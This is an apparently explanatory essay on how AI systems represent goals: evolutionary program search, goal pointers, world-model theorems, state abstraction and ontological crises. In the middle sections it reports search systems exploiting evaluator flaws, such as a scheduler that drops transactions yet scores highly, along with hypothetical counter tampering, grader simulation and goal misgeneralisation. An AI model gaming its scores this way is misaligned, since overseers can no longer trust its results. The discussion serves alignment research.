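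Other groups have since built similar systems. The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single Python script that broke ten records for packing circles, at a total cost of $28.

These systems show how much a search can achieve with an external score, but their language model also has some knowledge of the goal. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, explains that users also describe the problem to it in ordinary language. The model can therefore draw on a concept of, say, a graph without triangles. It doesn't know which program will produce the best such graph, and the evaluator supplies that information. A run in which the model received only programs and scores would be a closer match to the agent at the tray.

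An experiment by Georgiev and colleagues shows how much the model's own knowledge matters. They asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite space such that every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. In a plane with q² points, where q is a perfect square, AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out only on the order of q log q points. When the researchers mentioned that it was possible to leave out about q^(3/2), without giving a construction, it immediately found sets that left out a number of that order. The evaluator was the same, so the improvement came from better proposals. A cheaper language model was the most economical choice for an easier problem, but it failed to find the most elaborate constructions for this one.

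The form of the score also matters. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues could have counted the pairs that touched, but they had more success with a score based on the distances between cylinders, which distinguishes cylinders that nearly touch from those that are far apart.

### Is the optimizer the model or the whole loop?

If a language model proposes programs and separate code selects them, it's unclear which of the two is doing the optimizing, because the results depend on both. Graphcore Research's *AlphaEvolve*, a summary of the system's technical report, says that performance fell significantly when the developers removed the evolutionary loop and repeatedly asked the model to improve the initial program. It also fell when they used only small models.

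*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) held the model and the evaluator fixed and compared three search strategies on five tasks, with 40 independent runs of 200 iterations each. On a task of planning data transfers between cloud servers, the strategy EvoX came last when judged by a single run but first when judged by the best of 40 runs. So a result from such a system cannot be credited to the language model alone, and even the ranking of search strategies depends on how many runs each one gets.

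The loop can be simple, though. The circle-packing script calls a language model once per iteration and keeps only the current best, with no database of earlier programs. An independent verifier checks the results. This setup is enough for improvements to accumulate.

If a user replaces AlphaEvolve's evaluator with one that rewards something else, the population of programs will start to move toward the new target, even if the language model is unchanged. The whole loop keeps steering toward the goal that the evaluator defines, and in that sense holds it. The model may share that goal to the extent that the prompt describes it. In the tray example, the agent alone does not pursue radioactivity, but the agent and the technician together do, and they have a Geiger counter whose reading varies with it. The same reasoning applies if the loop searches over something other than programs, such as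 the weights that specify which reward a pretrained reinforcement learner should pursue.

An agent that has its own concept of a goal can keep pursuing it when nobody is scoring the agent, but an agent that depends on an outside evaluator cannot.

### Pointing to a goal through other people

People often aim at things they cannot identify. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that he could not tell an elm from a beech. Yet his word "elm" still referred to elms, because others in his community could tell the difference and he was willing to defer to them. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. Someone who wants an elm in the garden can therefore ask a nursery for one and get the right tree, even if their only concept of an elm is "whatever the experts call an elm".

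A machine could use a pointer of this kind. The agent at the tray might have the goal of picking "a stone with the property that the technician tests for". This gives the goal a definite referent, but the pointer alone doesn't raise the agent's gain above zero. The agent also needs access to the technician's verdicts, and the verdicts have to vary with the property. If the technician sometimes errs, the verdicts are only as useful as any other equally reliable cue, such as colour on the second tray.

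The agent must also be able to find the expert, which may be hard. Arbital discusses the proposal that an AI which is unsure how to interpret its goal should ask its programmers. The AI would then need a concept of a programmer, which could also fail. If it defines programmers as things made of carbon atoms and later comes to describe the world in terms of quantum fields, it may no longer be able to identify them. With a pointer, the agent has to represent the people who know about elms or isotopes instead of the elms or isotopes themselves. This helps when the people are easier to recognise than the property, as they were for Putnam.

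### When the search settles on the score

A search guided only by a score favours whatever scores well, including candidates that exploit a mistake in the evaluator. Oved and colleagues found a clear case in the task of scheduling 100 database transactions so that all of them finish as early as possible. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice in the schedule but not that every transaction appeared. One strategy's best program scheduled a single transaction and scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result. Another strategy's best program dropped about 45 of the 100 transactions in one workload and completed the others, which is harder to notice because the score was only moderately higher.

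The extreme version appeared in two of the first strategy's 40 runs. A researcher who made only one run would probably have missed it, so a larger search can reveal flaws that a smaller one would miss. Georgiev and colleagues also saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes. In some problems, for example, a function had to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator checked it only at a finite number of points.

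The evidence does not establish that the language model had the wrong concept of the task in either case. A model may correctly represent that a scheduler should schedule everything and still propose many programs. The loop then keeps the program that scores best, even if it does not do what the score was meant to measure.

A pointer can go wrong in the same way, depending on what it points to. Suppose the agent can hold a radioactive sample next to the Geiger counter, so that the counter clicks at every stone. If the agent's goal is to pick a stone that makes the counter click, this tampering lets it succeed with any stone, just as painting a stone red did for the red-seeking agent. But tampering is useless to an agent whose goal is to pick a stone with the property that makes an untampered counter click, because it destroys the agent's evidence about which stones have that property.

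To hold the second goal, the agent needs a model in which some hidden property of the stones causes the clicks, but other things can cause them too. A channel for scores is not enough. This concept of the property is thin, since the agent may know nothing else about it. But it lets the agent treat the clicks as evidence of the property, and would give it a reason to ask for a second counter if the first seemed faulty. The agent still could not identify a radioactive stone by itself, just as Putnam could not identify an elm.

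### What an agent must know without a score

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve a wide range of goals over several steps must have a world model, even though search with an evaluator may suggest that a sufficiently capable agent needs no internal knowledge of the world. They define a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, that is, the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*.

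Their theorem concerns an agent that receives a description of a goal and acts on it. A simple goal is to reach one of a specified set of states or to take one of a specified set of actions, and a composite goal can require up to *n* of these in order or offer alternatives. The agent must achieve every such goal with at least 1 − δ times the probability that the best possible agent would. Anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can then estimate each transition probability with an error of at most

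√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.11 when *n* is 51 and about 0.05 when *n* is 201. So an agent can be far from perfect and still have to encode an accurate model, if it can handle long sequences.

The proof offers the agent a choice between two bets on a lever that works with some unknown probability. The goal is either to press a left button and then have the lever work at most *k* times in 100 pulls, or to press a right button and then have it work more than *k* times. A competent agent presses the button that goes with the likelier outcome. If the lever works 70% of the time, the agent switches from right to left as *k* rises past about 70, so we can estimate the probability from its choices.

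The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its rules don't change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent observes the state fully and doesn't randomise. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes these two assumptions, though the result for randomising agents requires δ to be below one half. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a good model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

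None of this requires the agent to have a separate concept for each goal. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 100 state-action pairs, so 2^100 (about 10^30) sets of pairs could serve as simple goals, but the transition model has only 2,000 probabilities. An agent that has such a model and can read a goal's description can work out what to do, even for goals it has never encountered. The proof uses only a small selection of composite goals. Richens and colleagues note that the theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses that model to plan.

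But every goal in the theorem is a set of states and actions that the environment's description already distinguishes, and in the original version the agent observes all of those distinctions. The theorem therefore shows what an agent must know to achieve many goals within its ontology, but leaves open what the agent can do about a goal outside that ontology.

The theorem also does not apply to an agent that uses a score to search for a way to achieve one goal, because it assumes an agent that is competent across many goals and has no evaluator to consult. It does not cover immediate goals either. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only has to choose the best next step, its policy need not contain any information about the transition probabilities, even if the agent is optimal. Picking a stone from the tray is such a task.

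A world model and a score can substitute for each other to some extent. With an accurate model, an agent can test plans in simulation instead of in the world, which matters when real trials are slow or can't be undone. If the agent learned to predict the technician's verdicts, it could also rely less on the technician. But to predict them better than chance before the test, the agent would need some feature that varied with radioactivity, and the goal would then no longer lie outside its ontology.

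## What is lost when the system's concepts divide the world at the wrong grain?

Suppose the agent at the tray must pick a stone of weight grade 3. Sixteen of the 64 stones have that grade, so a random pick succeeds one time in four. An agent that could tell all four grades apart would always succeed, a gain of log₂(1 ÷ 0.25) = 2 bits. This agent stores weight only as light (grade 1 or 2) or heavy (grade 3 or 4). By picking a heavy stone, it succeeds half the time and gains log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.25) = 1 bit. It can't get the second bit from anything else it stores, because each of its eight descriptions of heavy stones fits two stones of grade 3 and two of grade 4.

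Because the agent can search the whole tray, its best strategy is to pick from the cell in which the largest share of stones meets the goal. (A cell, as before, is a set of stones that the agent describes identically.) With its features fixed, the most it can gain is therefore

log₂ (largest share in any cell ÷ share on the whole tray)

For grade 3, the two shares are one half and one quarter. For radioactivity on the same tray, both were one half, so the agent gained nothing.

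### Too coarse, too fine, or across the lines

An ontology is too coarse for a goal if it omits some of the distinctions the goal depends on and adds no others, as when it puts grades 3 and 4 in the same cell. It is too fine if it makes all of those distinctions and many others that don't matter to the goal. It cuts across the goal if it omits some of the goal's distinctions and makes different ones in their place.

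The goal is now to pick any heavy stone, which a random pick achieves half the time. Each row of the table describes an agent that groups the weight grades differently. The last column is for a different task, in which the agent labels all 64 stones as light or heavy.

| Cells | Fit with the goal | Gain from picking one stone | Stones labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2; 3 and 4 | exact | 1 bit | 64 |
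| 1; 2; 3; 4 | too fine | 1 bit | 64 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 together | too coarse | 0 bits | 32 |
| 1; 2, 3 and 4 | cuts across | 0.42 bits | 48 |
| 1, 2 and 3; 4 | cuts across | 1 bit | 48 |
| 1 and 4; 2 and 3 | cuts across | 0 bits | 32 |

The agent that sets grade 1 apart and the agent that sets grade 4 apart label the same number of stones correctly. But the second always finds a heavy stone, because it can pick one of grade 4, while the first succeeds only two times in three. A cell that straddles the goal's boundary therefore does no harm in this task if another cell lies wholly inside the goal. The agent in the last row has as many weight categories as the agent in the first row, but they give it no information about whether a stone is heavy, so for that agent the goal is absent in the sense defined earlier.

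A commenter on John Wentworth's post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* gives a less artificial example of concepts that cut across each other. People call something easy to understand when it takes them little effort. An AI that has nothing like effort may lack this category and instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. The commenter expects the worst mismatches in concepts whose boundaries depend on how the thinker's own mind works, such as "appealing", and fewer in concepts for predicting the natural world, such as "electron".

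### Blackwell's comparison

The statistician David Blackwell proved a general theorem about such comparisons in the early 1950s. In this theorem, a source of information is a rule that gives a signal, perhaps with some randomness, for each state of the world. Source B is a garbling of source A if someone who had only A's signal could produce B's signal from it, using dice if necessary. Blackwell's theorem is that A serves every decision maker at least as well as B, whatever the available actions, payoffs and initial probabilities, if and only if B is a garbling of A.

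The proof is short when each source is a partition, meaning a division of the possible states into cells. If every cell of A fits inside a cell of B, an agent with A can ignore the extra detail and do whatever an agent with B would do. Otherwise, some cell of A contains two states that B separates. If both agents are asked whether the world is in the B cell that contains the first of those states, the agent with B always answers correctly, but the agent with A has to give the same answer in both states, so it gets one of them wrong.

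When two partitions cut across each other, which one is better therefore depends on the goal. "Light" (1 or 2) and "heavy" (3 or 4) are better categories for finding a heavy stone, while "middling" (2 or 3) and "extreme" (1 or 4) are better for finding a middling one.

The theorem also explains why computation cannot repair a coarse description. Anything the agent computes from the description is a garbling of it, so the result cannot be more useful than the description itself. This limits the agent only if it discards the distinction before it chooses. The agent at the tray senses the full weight grade and then reduces it to light or heavy. A policy that could consult the original reading, or weigh the stone again, could gain the full 2 bits. The agent could also sort the stones into a light box and a heavy box and let a colleague with a scale take a grade 3 stone from the heavy box, because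 the stones keep their grades however the agent labels them.

Even a permanent loss of detail does no harm when the same action is right for all the merged states. A doctor who cannot tell two species of bacteria apart loses nothing if one antibiotic cures both infections. But if one species becomes resistant to that antibiotic, patients can die because the doctor does not know which species they have.

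By Blackwell's theorem, a finer partition is never worse for a decision maker who already knows what each signal implies and can work out the best response without effort. An agent that has to learn these things needs more data and computation to use the extra detail.

### Merging states in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers study coarse concepts under the name of state abstraction, which merges the states of a Markov decision process into a smaller number of cells. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) describes the usual construction, in which each cell's rewards and transition probabilities are weighted averages over the states inside it. The agent plans in this smaller model and then, in the real environment, takes the action the plan prescribes for its current cell.

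In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman worked out which mergers are harmless. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise the results for five criteria, which merge two states if:

- they have the same rewards and the same probabilities of leading to each cell;
- every action is worth the same in both, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards;
- every action is worth the same in both, given the best policy afterwards;
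- they have the same best action, and it is worth the same in both;
- they have the same best action.

Under any of the first four criteria, the best plan for the merged model is also the best policy in the real environment. Under the last one it may not be, even though the merged states call for the same action. Suppose two rooms each contain a safe, one holding £100 and the other £10, and the best action in either room is to open the safe. An agent that merges the rooms and weights them equally will value each at £55. If it can either take £30 or enter the £10 room, it will enter the room and end up £20 worse off. The agent could still have followed the best policy, which is to take the £30 and to open any safe it comes across, but the averaged value led it to plan badly. Walsh and colleagues therefore note that methods that search directly among policies may still work with such mergers.

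Learning by trial and error gives similar results. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, finds the best policy under the first three criteria. Under the fourth, its estimates may never settle, but choosing the action with the highest estimate is still optimal. Under the fifth, it can settle on a suboptimal policy.

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a small grid world that also has a colour and a counter, each with *d* possible values, so the number of states grows as *d*². Merging states with equal action values removes the counter, so the number grows only as *d*. Merging states with the same best action and the same value for it also removes the colour, so the number no longer depends on *d*. Merging by best action alone keeps only the horizontal position, but planning with it gives a suboptimal policy.

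### Merging states that are nearly alike

States in a realistic environment are rarely identical, so exact criteria may permit no mergers at all. Abel and colleagues therefore allow small differences and prove a limit on the resulting loss:

V*(s) − V_φ(s) ≤ 2ε ÷ (1 − γ)²

Here V*(s) is the expected total reward from state *s* under the best policy, and V_φ(s) is the expected total under the plan the agent made with merged states. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward *t* steps away count γ^t times as much as an immediate one. Each reward lies between 0 and 1. An action's value is the total reward from taking it once and acting optimally afterwards, and ε is the most by which any action's value may differ between two states in the same cell.

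The argument has three steps:

1. Averaging over a cell introduces an error of at most ε each time the planner looks a step ahead. After discounting, these errors add up to at most ε/(1 − γ), so the planner's estimate of any action is off by no more than that.
2. The planner may overrate a poor action by this amount and underrate the best one by the same amount. One wrong choice therefore costs at most 2ε/(1 − γ).
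3. The agent may make such a mistake at every step. Adding up the discounted losses gives another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

The loss is zero when ε is zero, but the guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. Abel and colleagues used γ = 0.95 in their experiments, which makes the largest possible total reward 20 and the bound 800ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent might lose up to 8 of the 20. At ε = 0.025, the bound reaches 20 and no longer excludes any possible loss.

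The paper proves similar bounds for three other criteria. For example, if merged states have rewards and transition probabilities within ε of each other, the bound for an environment with *n* states is 2ε(1 + γ(*n* − 1))/(1 − γ)³. With 100 states and γ = 0.95, this bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.000013.

These are worst cases, and in the experiments the loss depended heavily on the task. In a grid called Upworld, 10 rows high and 4 columns wide, the agent earns a reward for reaching the top. All the states in a row are equivalent, so the 40 states can be merged into 10 without loss, and a wider grid would still need only 10. In an environment with 100 states and random transitions, no two states were exactly alike, but performance declined smoothly as ε rose because many policies were nearly as good as the best one.

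In Taxi, where the agent has to collect passengers and deliver them to their destinations, merging states did not reduce performance until ε reached about 0.025, after which performance dropped sharply. Abel and colleagues attribute this to the all-or-nothing goal, under which the agent earns no reward once merging removes information it needs for a delivery.

### A permanent loss or a longer apprenticeship

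A single ε hides the difference between merged states that have different values and merged states that call for different actions. Guan, Maity and Tsiotras (2026), in *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning*, separate the two. They prove that the values the agent computes for its cells differ from the true optimal values by at most

(2ε + δ) ÷ (1 − β)

In this formula, β is the discount factor and ε is half the largest spread of optimal values inside any cell. The term δ measures what the agent loses by having to treat every state in a cell alike, and it is zero if one action is best throughout each cell. The formula bounds the error in the agent's estimates, not the reward it forgoes, so it doesn't replace the bound in Abel and colleagues' paper. Guan and colleagues use the distinction to decide where an agent needs more detail. Their algorithm estimates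 action values for the parts of a cell and splits the cell if these differ enough from the action values for the whole cell. State values alone would not reveal the problem, because δ depends on the choice between actions.

Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, compare the cost of coarse concepts with the cost of learning. Their agents act in episodes of H steps and see only which cell they are in. The paper measures how badly a partition fits the environment by

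H·η_R + ½·H²·η_P

where η_R is the largest difference in reward between two states in the same cell, and η_P is the largest difference in where those states lead, added up over all destination cells. In ten-step episodes with η_R = 0.01 and η_P = 0.02, the result is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, out of a maximum reward of 10 per episode. Small differences in where states lead matter more here than small differences in reward, because their effects accumulate over the remaining steps.

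This quantity limits, up to a constant factor, what an agent loses per episode by treating each cell as a single state. In the worst case, this loss persists for any agent that acts through the partition, however many episodes it plays. *Concurrent Learning with Aggregated States via Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration* (2025) cites a similar earlier result that if merged states differ at all in value, then in some environment no algorithm confined to the cells can find the best policy.

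The performance an agent loses in each episode because it is still learning shrinks toward zero with experience, whereas the loss from a bad partition may not. For a standard algorithm in Kandemir and Çelikok's analysis, the total loss from learning grows only as the square root of the product of the number of cells and the number of steps played. Merging 10,000 states into 100 cells makes this loss ten times smaller. A coarse ontology may therefore be better for an agent with little experience and worse for one with a lot.

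*Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes the same trade-off. With fewer cells, the agent has more data for each and learns faster, but without a limit on the loss it may end up arbitrarily worse off. According to *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (2025), coarser cells also raise the bound on expected loss for an agent that considers only a subset of its possible actions.

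### Why an agent may not notice

An agent that plans with averages can't tell from them that its cells are too coarse. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives counterexamples in which an averaged model makes reaching a goal look more likely, or less likely, than it is. Two other constructions avoid this, one by giving each transition probability as a range and the other by treating the missing detail as an opponent's choice. Both yield best-case and worst-case values that are certain to enclose the true one. In the tray example, the averaged model puts the chance that a given heavy stone has grade 3 at one half, whereas a best-case and worst-case model gives only the range from 0 to 1. The range doesn't help the agent pick a better stone, but it shows that the agent's categories don't determine the stone's grade.

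An agent that learns its own categories can also mislead itself. Some world models, including joint-embedding predictive architectures, predict their own internal description of what comes next instead of the raw observation. Kandemir and Çelikok analyse an agent that chooses between partitions by how well each predicts its own labels. A partition that merges states with different best actions can score very well on this test, and the data the agent collects while using it never provide evidence against it. The agent then loses a fixed amount in every episode. In an extreme case, an agent whose only category for the tray was "stone" would make only correct predictions but gain 0 bits on every goal in this section.

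The paper's remedy is to judge all the candidate partitions by the same standard, which is how well they account for rewards and future value. An agent that does this learns to act nearly optimally, provided that one of its candidates is suitable. In the tray example, a score would serve the same purpose. An agent that picks heavy stones and sees half of them fail has evidence that "heavy" groups together stones it needs to tell apart.

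### When the ontology is too fine

An agent with too fine an ontology can express the goal exactly, so it faces no hard limit of this kind, but it needs more data to learn the goal. Suppose an agent treats each of the 64 combinations of properties on the tray as a separate, unrelated category, and can learn which combinations meet a goal only from scores. It needs 64 scores, whereas an agent that already knows that only the weight grade matters needs four.

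Irrelevant detail can also distract an agent from its goal. In the theory of active inference, agents choose actions partly for the information they expect to get. Kandemir and Çelikok describe such an agent that already knows the rewards and everything else it needs to earn them, but still seeks information about which detailed observations go with each category. It prefers a worse action because that action produces many different observations. If the environment has more than about twice as many states as the agent has episodes, the agent's total loss grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

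Wentworth's post about Yudkowsky considers a much more extreme case, in which the natural abstraction hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is roughly that most human concepts have a faithful and reasonably short translation into the ontology of any powerful AI. Wentworth reads Yudkowsky as rejecting it, and gives that position about a 10–20% chance of being right. To illustrate, Wentworth imagines an AI that models the whole world directly in terms of quantum fields. The model includes people and companies, because it includes the fields that make them up, but the AI never reasons with the concept of either.

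A reader objected that such an AI could construct human concepts whenever it needed them, much as a physicist can ignore relativity when solving a school mechanics problem. Wentworth asked why it would do this when, to pass an exam, it could simulate the grader's response to each possible answer and submit whichever earned the marks.

The reader then asked why it would matter that the AI didn't use human concepts if it performed just as well without them. The reader suggested that people could ask it to optimise a company in a way they would accept after long deliberation. Wentworth replied that "just as well" would be measured against the goal as the AI understood it, and that in unfamiliar situations its notions of "the company" and of "accepting" might differ greatly from people's. The reader answered that the AI could easily work out what people meant. If it was unsure whether something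 was part of the company, it could predict what a person would say if asked.

The reader is right that the information is available. A perfect simulation of the world includes everything people would say about companies, so the AI's ontology doesn't prevent it from predicting their answers. But an agent can predict a judgment without aiming to satisfy it. It might know exactly which stones the technician would call grade 3 and still pick red ones, because its goal is to pick red ones. The reader's proposal works only if the AI's goal is to do what people would judge acceptable. That goal is a pointer to other people's judgment, like the pointer to the technician's test, and in this ontology the AI would have to pick out those people in terms of quantum fields.

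Another participant argued that training might not produce the right pointer. Developers cannot specify a person in terms of quantum fields, so they would reward the AI for outputs that match a person's verdicts. This might teach it to track the person's judgment, or some other physical quantity that agreed with the verdicts during training, such as the vibrations of the air where the person sat. The two goals diverge when the person leaves the room. Someone suggested that a person could always be present, but the participant doubted that anyone could check everything a widely used system does. The worry is an instance of goal misgeneralisation, and a very fine ontology makes it worse only if it contains more of these accidental matches or makes the intended one harder to find.

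The example's relevance to real systems depends on how much they have to compress. The participant who defended it conceded that nobody could compute such a simulation, and offered it as a worst case. A system with limited computing power has to summarise. One commenter expected an AI that predicts people efficiently to represent human values fairly explicitly, because predicting people takes little computation if they are treated as if they pursue goals. The commenter saw no reason to think the AI would adopt those values, but thought that having them somewhere in the model would give researchers something to work with.

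Another commenter argued that an AI whose concepts had nothing in common with human ones could not learn from human science either, because it would not understand the books, and would need decades or longer to catch up. This is a good argument against an ontology that lacks the distinctions human concepts draw, but it has less force against the quantum simulator, which needs no books to predict what will happen. Wentworth's post also says that assuming no faithful translation exists is a simplification. On the view it attributes to Yudkowsky, it is more realistic to expect that a translation exists but is very long in the AI's own terms, so developers would need great precision to instil it.

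## What happens to a goal when the system replaces its ontology?

A goal can fit a system's ontology at first and stop fitting later, because the system has found a better way to describe the world. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent schooled in classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. If a quantum theory replaces the classical one, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new ontology may not refer to them at all. The agent then cannot plan, because it has no way to evaluate the states it now thinks possible. (AIXI, whose goals concern only its percepts, avoids the problem because the set of possible percepts doesn't change.)

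Arbital calls re-expressing a goal in the new ontology *rebinding*. When rebinding goes wrong, the goal's referent may be unreachable, so that no amount of computation leads the agent to it. It may be ambiguous, because several things in the new ontology could plausibly be what the goal was about. Or it may be just as definite as before but harder to compute.

### De Blanc's procedure

De Blanc works with finite state models. At each step, the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new hidden state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. The model consists of one table of transition probabilities for each action and one table of sensor probabilities. The agent has a utility for every state of its old model, but it now believes a new model with different states and the same actions and sensor readings.

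The procedure has four steps:

1. Propose a map φ that gives, for each new state, a probability distribution over old states.
2. Propose a second map from old states to new ones. De Blanc writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.
3. Score the two maps by how well each model can stand in for the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, translate the starting state into the old model, let the old model predict the result, and translate that back. Compare this with the new model's own prediction, do the same in the opposite direction, and compare the sensor readings that the two models predict. Measure each discrepancy by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other.
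4. Choose the pair of maps with the smallest total discrepancy, and give each new state *s* the average utility of the old states it maps to:

U_new(s) = Σ_t φ(t|s) · U_old(t)

Here φ(t|s) is the probability that the map assigns to old state *t*. The scoring rule reflects de Blanc's requirements for a good map. The map should depend only on how the states behave, not on their labels. If the models are identical apart from labels, the map should match each state with its counterpart, and if they are nearly identical, it should come close to doing so.

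### A corridor with an extra cell

In de Blanc's worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc's program started from random maps and made small changes that improved the score. Different runs ended with different maps, so he took the best of ten. The table shows that map, rounded, and the utilities it produces. The last column applies the same map to another goal, standing in the third of the four old cells.

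| New cell | Old cell it maps to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal survives. The agent should still stand at the right end, and it needed only some computation to find that out.

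The other goal has become ambiguous. The third cell of the old corridor was both next to the right end and two steps from the left end. In the longer corridor, these are two different cells. The map gives full credit to the cell next to the right end and about half credit to the middle cell, which is two steps from the left end. This credit depends only on how the cells behave, not on anyone's decision about how much each cell is worth.

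The map also makes the old model predict poorly from the middle of the corridor. An agent that moves right from the middle cell always reaches cell 4. If it translates the middle cell into the old ontology, predicts the move there and translates the result back, it gives cell 4 a probability of only 0.36 and the right end a probability of about 0.50. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other ontology and back nearly recovers it. This holds for the two ends, but the middle cell is recovered with a probability of only 0.276.

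### Limits of the procedure

De Blanc concedes that the method is ad hoc, applies only to one class of models and is intractable for large ones. The two maps for the corridor contain 40 numbers. A world with 100 independent two-valued properties has about 10^30 states, so a map between two ontologies of that size would need about 10^60 numbers. He leaves open how to handle changes to the agent's sensors or motors, models with time steps of different lengths, and continuous models. If a goal has a good translation, these problems mostly affect how hard the translation is to find.

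Other problems would remain even with unlimited computing power. Suppose an agent at the tray of 64 stones has separate states for isotope A and isotope B, but nothing that it senses or does ever depends on the isotope. If its new model has two such states as well, matching A with A scores exactly the same as matching A with B. The procedure cannot tell which is right however long it runs, so a goal about isotope A has become unreachable. (The agent gained 0 bits on that goal before the change too.)

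The formula for the new utilities also gives the same value to any two new states that map to the old ontology in the same way. An agent whose goal was to pick a heavy stone will be indifferent between grades 3 and 4 after it learns to distinguish them. That seems right for stones, but the transferred goal ignores any new distinction that the map discards, even one the designers would have cared about.

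The agent may also seek out states in the new ontology that the map wrongly matches with good states in the old one, much as a program search exploits a flaw in its evaluator.

### The diamond maximizer and quantum physics

Arbital uses its diamond maximizer to examine the problem in an agent with unlimited computing power. The goal can be hard to specify even though diamond has a simple chemical definition. A programmer may not know what carbon atoms ultimately consist of, and may not know how to find them in the agent's model even if the model contains them.

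Suppose programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei build an agent that considers only universes of classical atoms. The agent represents each atom as an object with a type number and a list of the atoms bonded to it. Carbon is type 6. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. Arbital calls this agent AIXI-atomic and makes several simplifying assumptions, such as that the agent knows how each simulated universe would produce the data from its webcam.

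AIXI-atomic then sees the results of quantum experiments. No ordinary arrangement of classical atoms explains them, but a universe of classical atoms could contain an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. Arbital predicts that this would be the agent's simplest hypothesis. AIXI-atomic would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the computer. Arbital doesn't predict what the agent would do in practice, but there is no reason to expect it to make many real diamonds.

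The agent still has its information about real diamonds. If its simulation of quantum physics is accurate, it predicts where they are as well as any physicist could. But it represents them as patterns in the computer's memory, and its utility function counts only atoms outside the computer. More computing power would not help, because the agent would use it to pursue the other goal. As long as the agent keeps its prior and its utility function, real diamonds are an unreachable referent. If a designer could rewrite the utility function, the obstacle would instead be the work of decoding the simulation, finding the nuclei with six protons, and counting the ones with the right bonds.

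Modern physics would not necessarily solve the problem. Arbital points out that people have known about quantum fields for less than a century and may yet discover something underneath them. It also predicts that the problem will arise long before an AI makes discoveries in physics, because a realistic agent will find more efficient ways to represent diamonds. For example, the agent may stop tracking individual atoms and describe a crystal by its mass and structure. The number of carbon atoms is still easy to calculate (a one-carat diamond has about 10^22), but the agent's model no longer contains the lists of type-6 objects that the utility function searches for.

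### Caring only about fundamental carbon

According to Arbital, AIXI-atomic in effect cares only about diamonds made of *fundamental* carbon atoms, meaning atoms with no parts. The argument is that an agent that considers a kind of universe impossible acts exactly like one that considers it possible but doesn't care what happens there.

Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.999 to a quantum universe and 0.001 to a classical one, and every outcome in the quantum universe has a utility of zero. If one action would create 10 diamonds in the classical universe and another would create 20, their expected utilities are 0.01 and 0.02, so the agent chooses the second. An agent certain that the universe was classical would compare 10 with 20 and make the same choice. The same is true of any other pair of actions, because the quantum universe adds zero to the expected utility of each.

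The designers wanted an agent that, after learning nuclear physics, would decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and keep making diamonds. According to Arbital, nobody has even a candidate formula for this kind of rebinding. De Blanc's procedure is arguably one, but nobody could run it on models of this size.

### Does carbon-14 count?

Suppose the agent can rebind its goal. Once it knows about neutrons, it can distinguish carbon-14 from the much more common carbon-12. Both have six protons and form the same bonds, but carbon-14 has two more neutrons. It is radioactive, and half of it turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. Does a diamond made of carbon-14 count toward the goal?

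The old ontology may not determine whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. If it identified carbon only by its chemical bonds, carbon-14 qualifies. If it also expected every carbon atom to have the same mass, carbon-14 meets one criterion but not the other. Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People might know all the facts about chimpanzees' brains and abilities and still not know how much they should care about chimpanzees. Redefining "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities would settle that moral question without anyone having considered it.

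*How toy models of ontology changes can be misleading* makes the same argument about carbon-13. An agent learns from examples that carbon-12 is good as diamond and bad in any other form, and that all other elements are bad. It can then treat carbon-13 like carbon-12 or like another element, since both rules fit every example. A formula that picks one of them relies on an assumption that isn't in the examples. The agent's other goals may help. If it makes diamonds for wedding rings, carbon-13 will probably do, but an agent that values purity might exclude it. The designers may also have preferences about how the agent should extend its goals.

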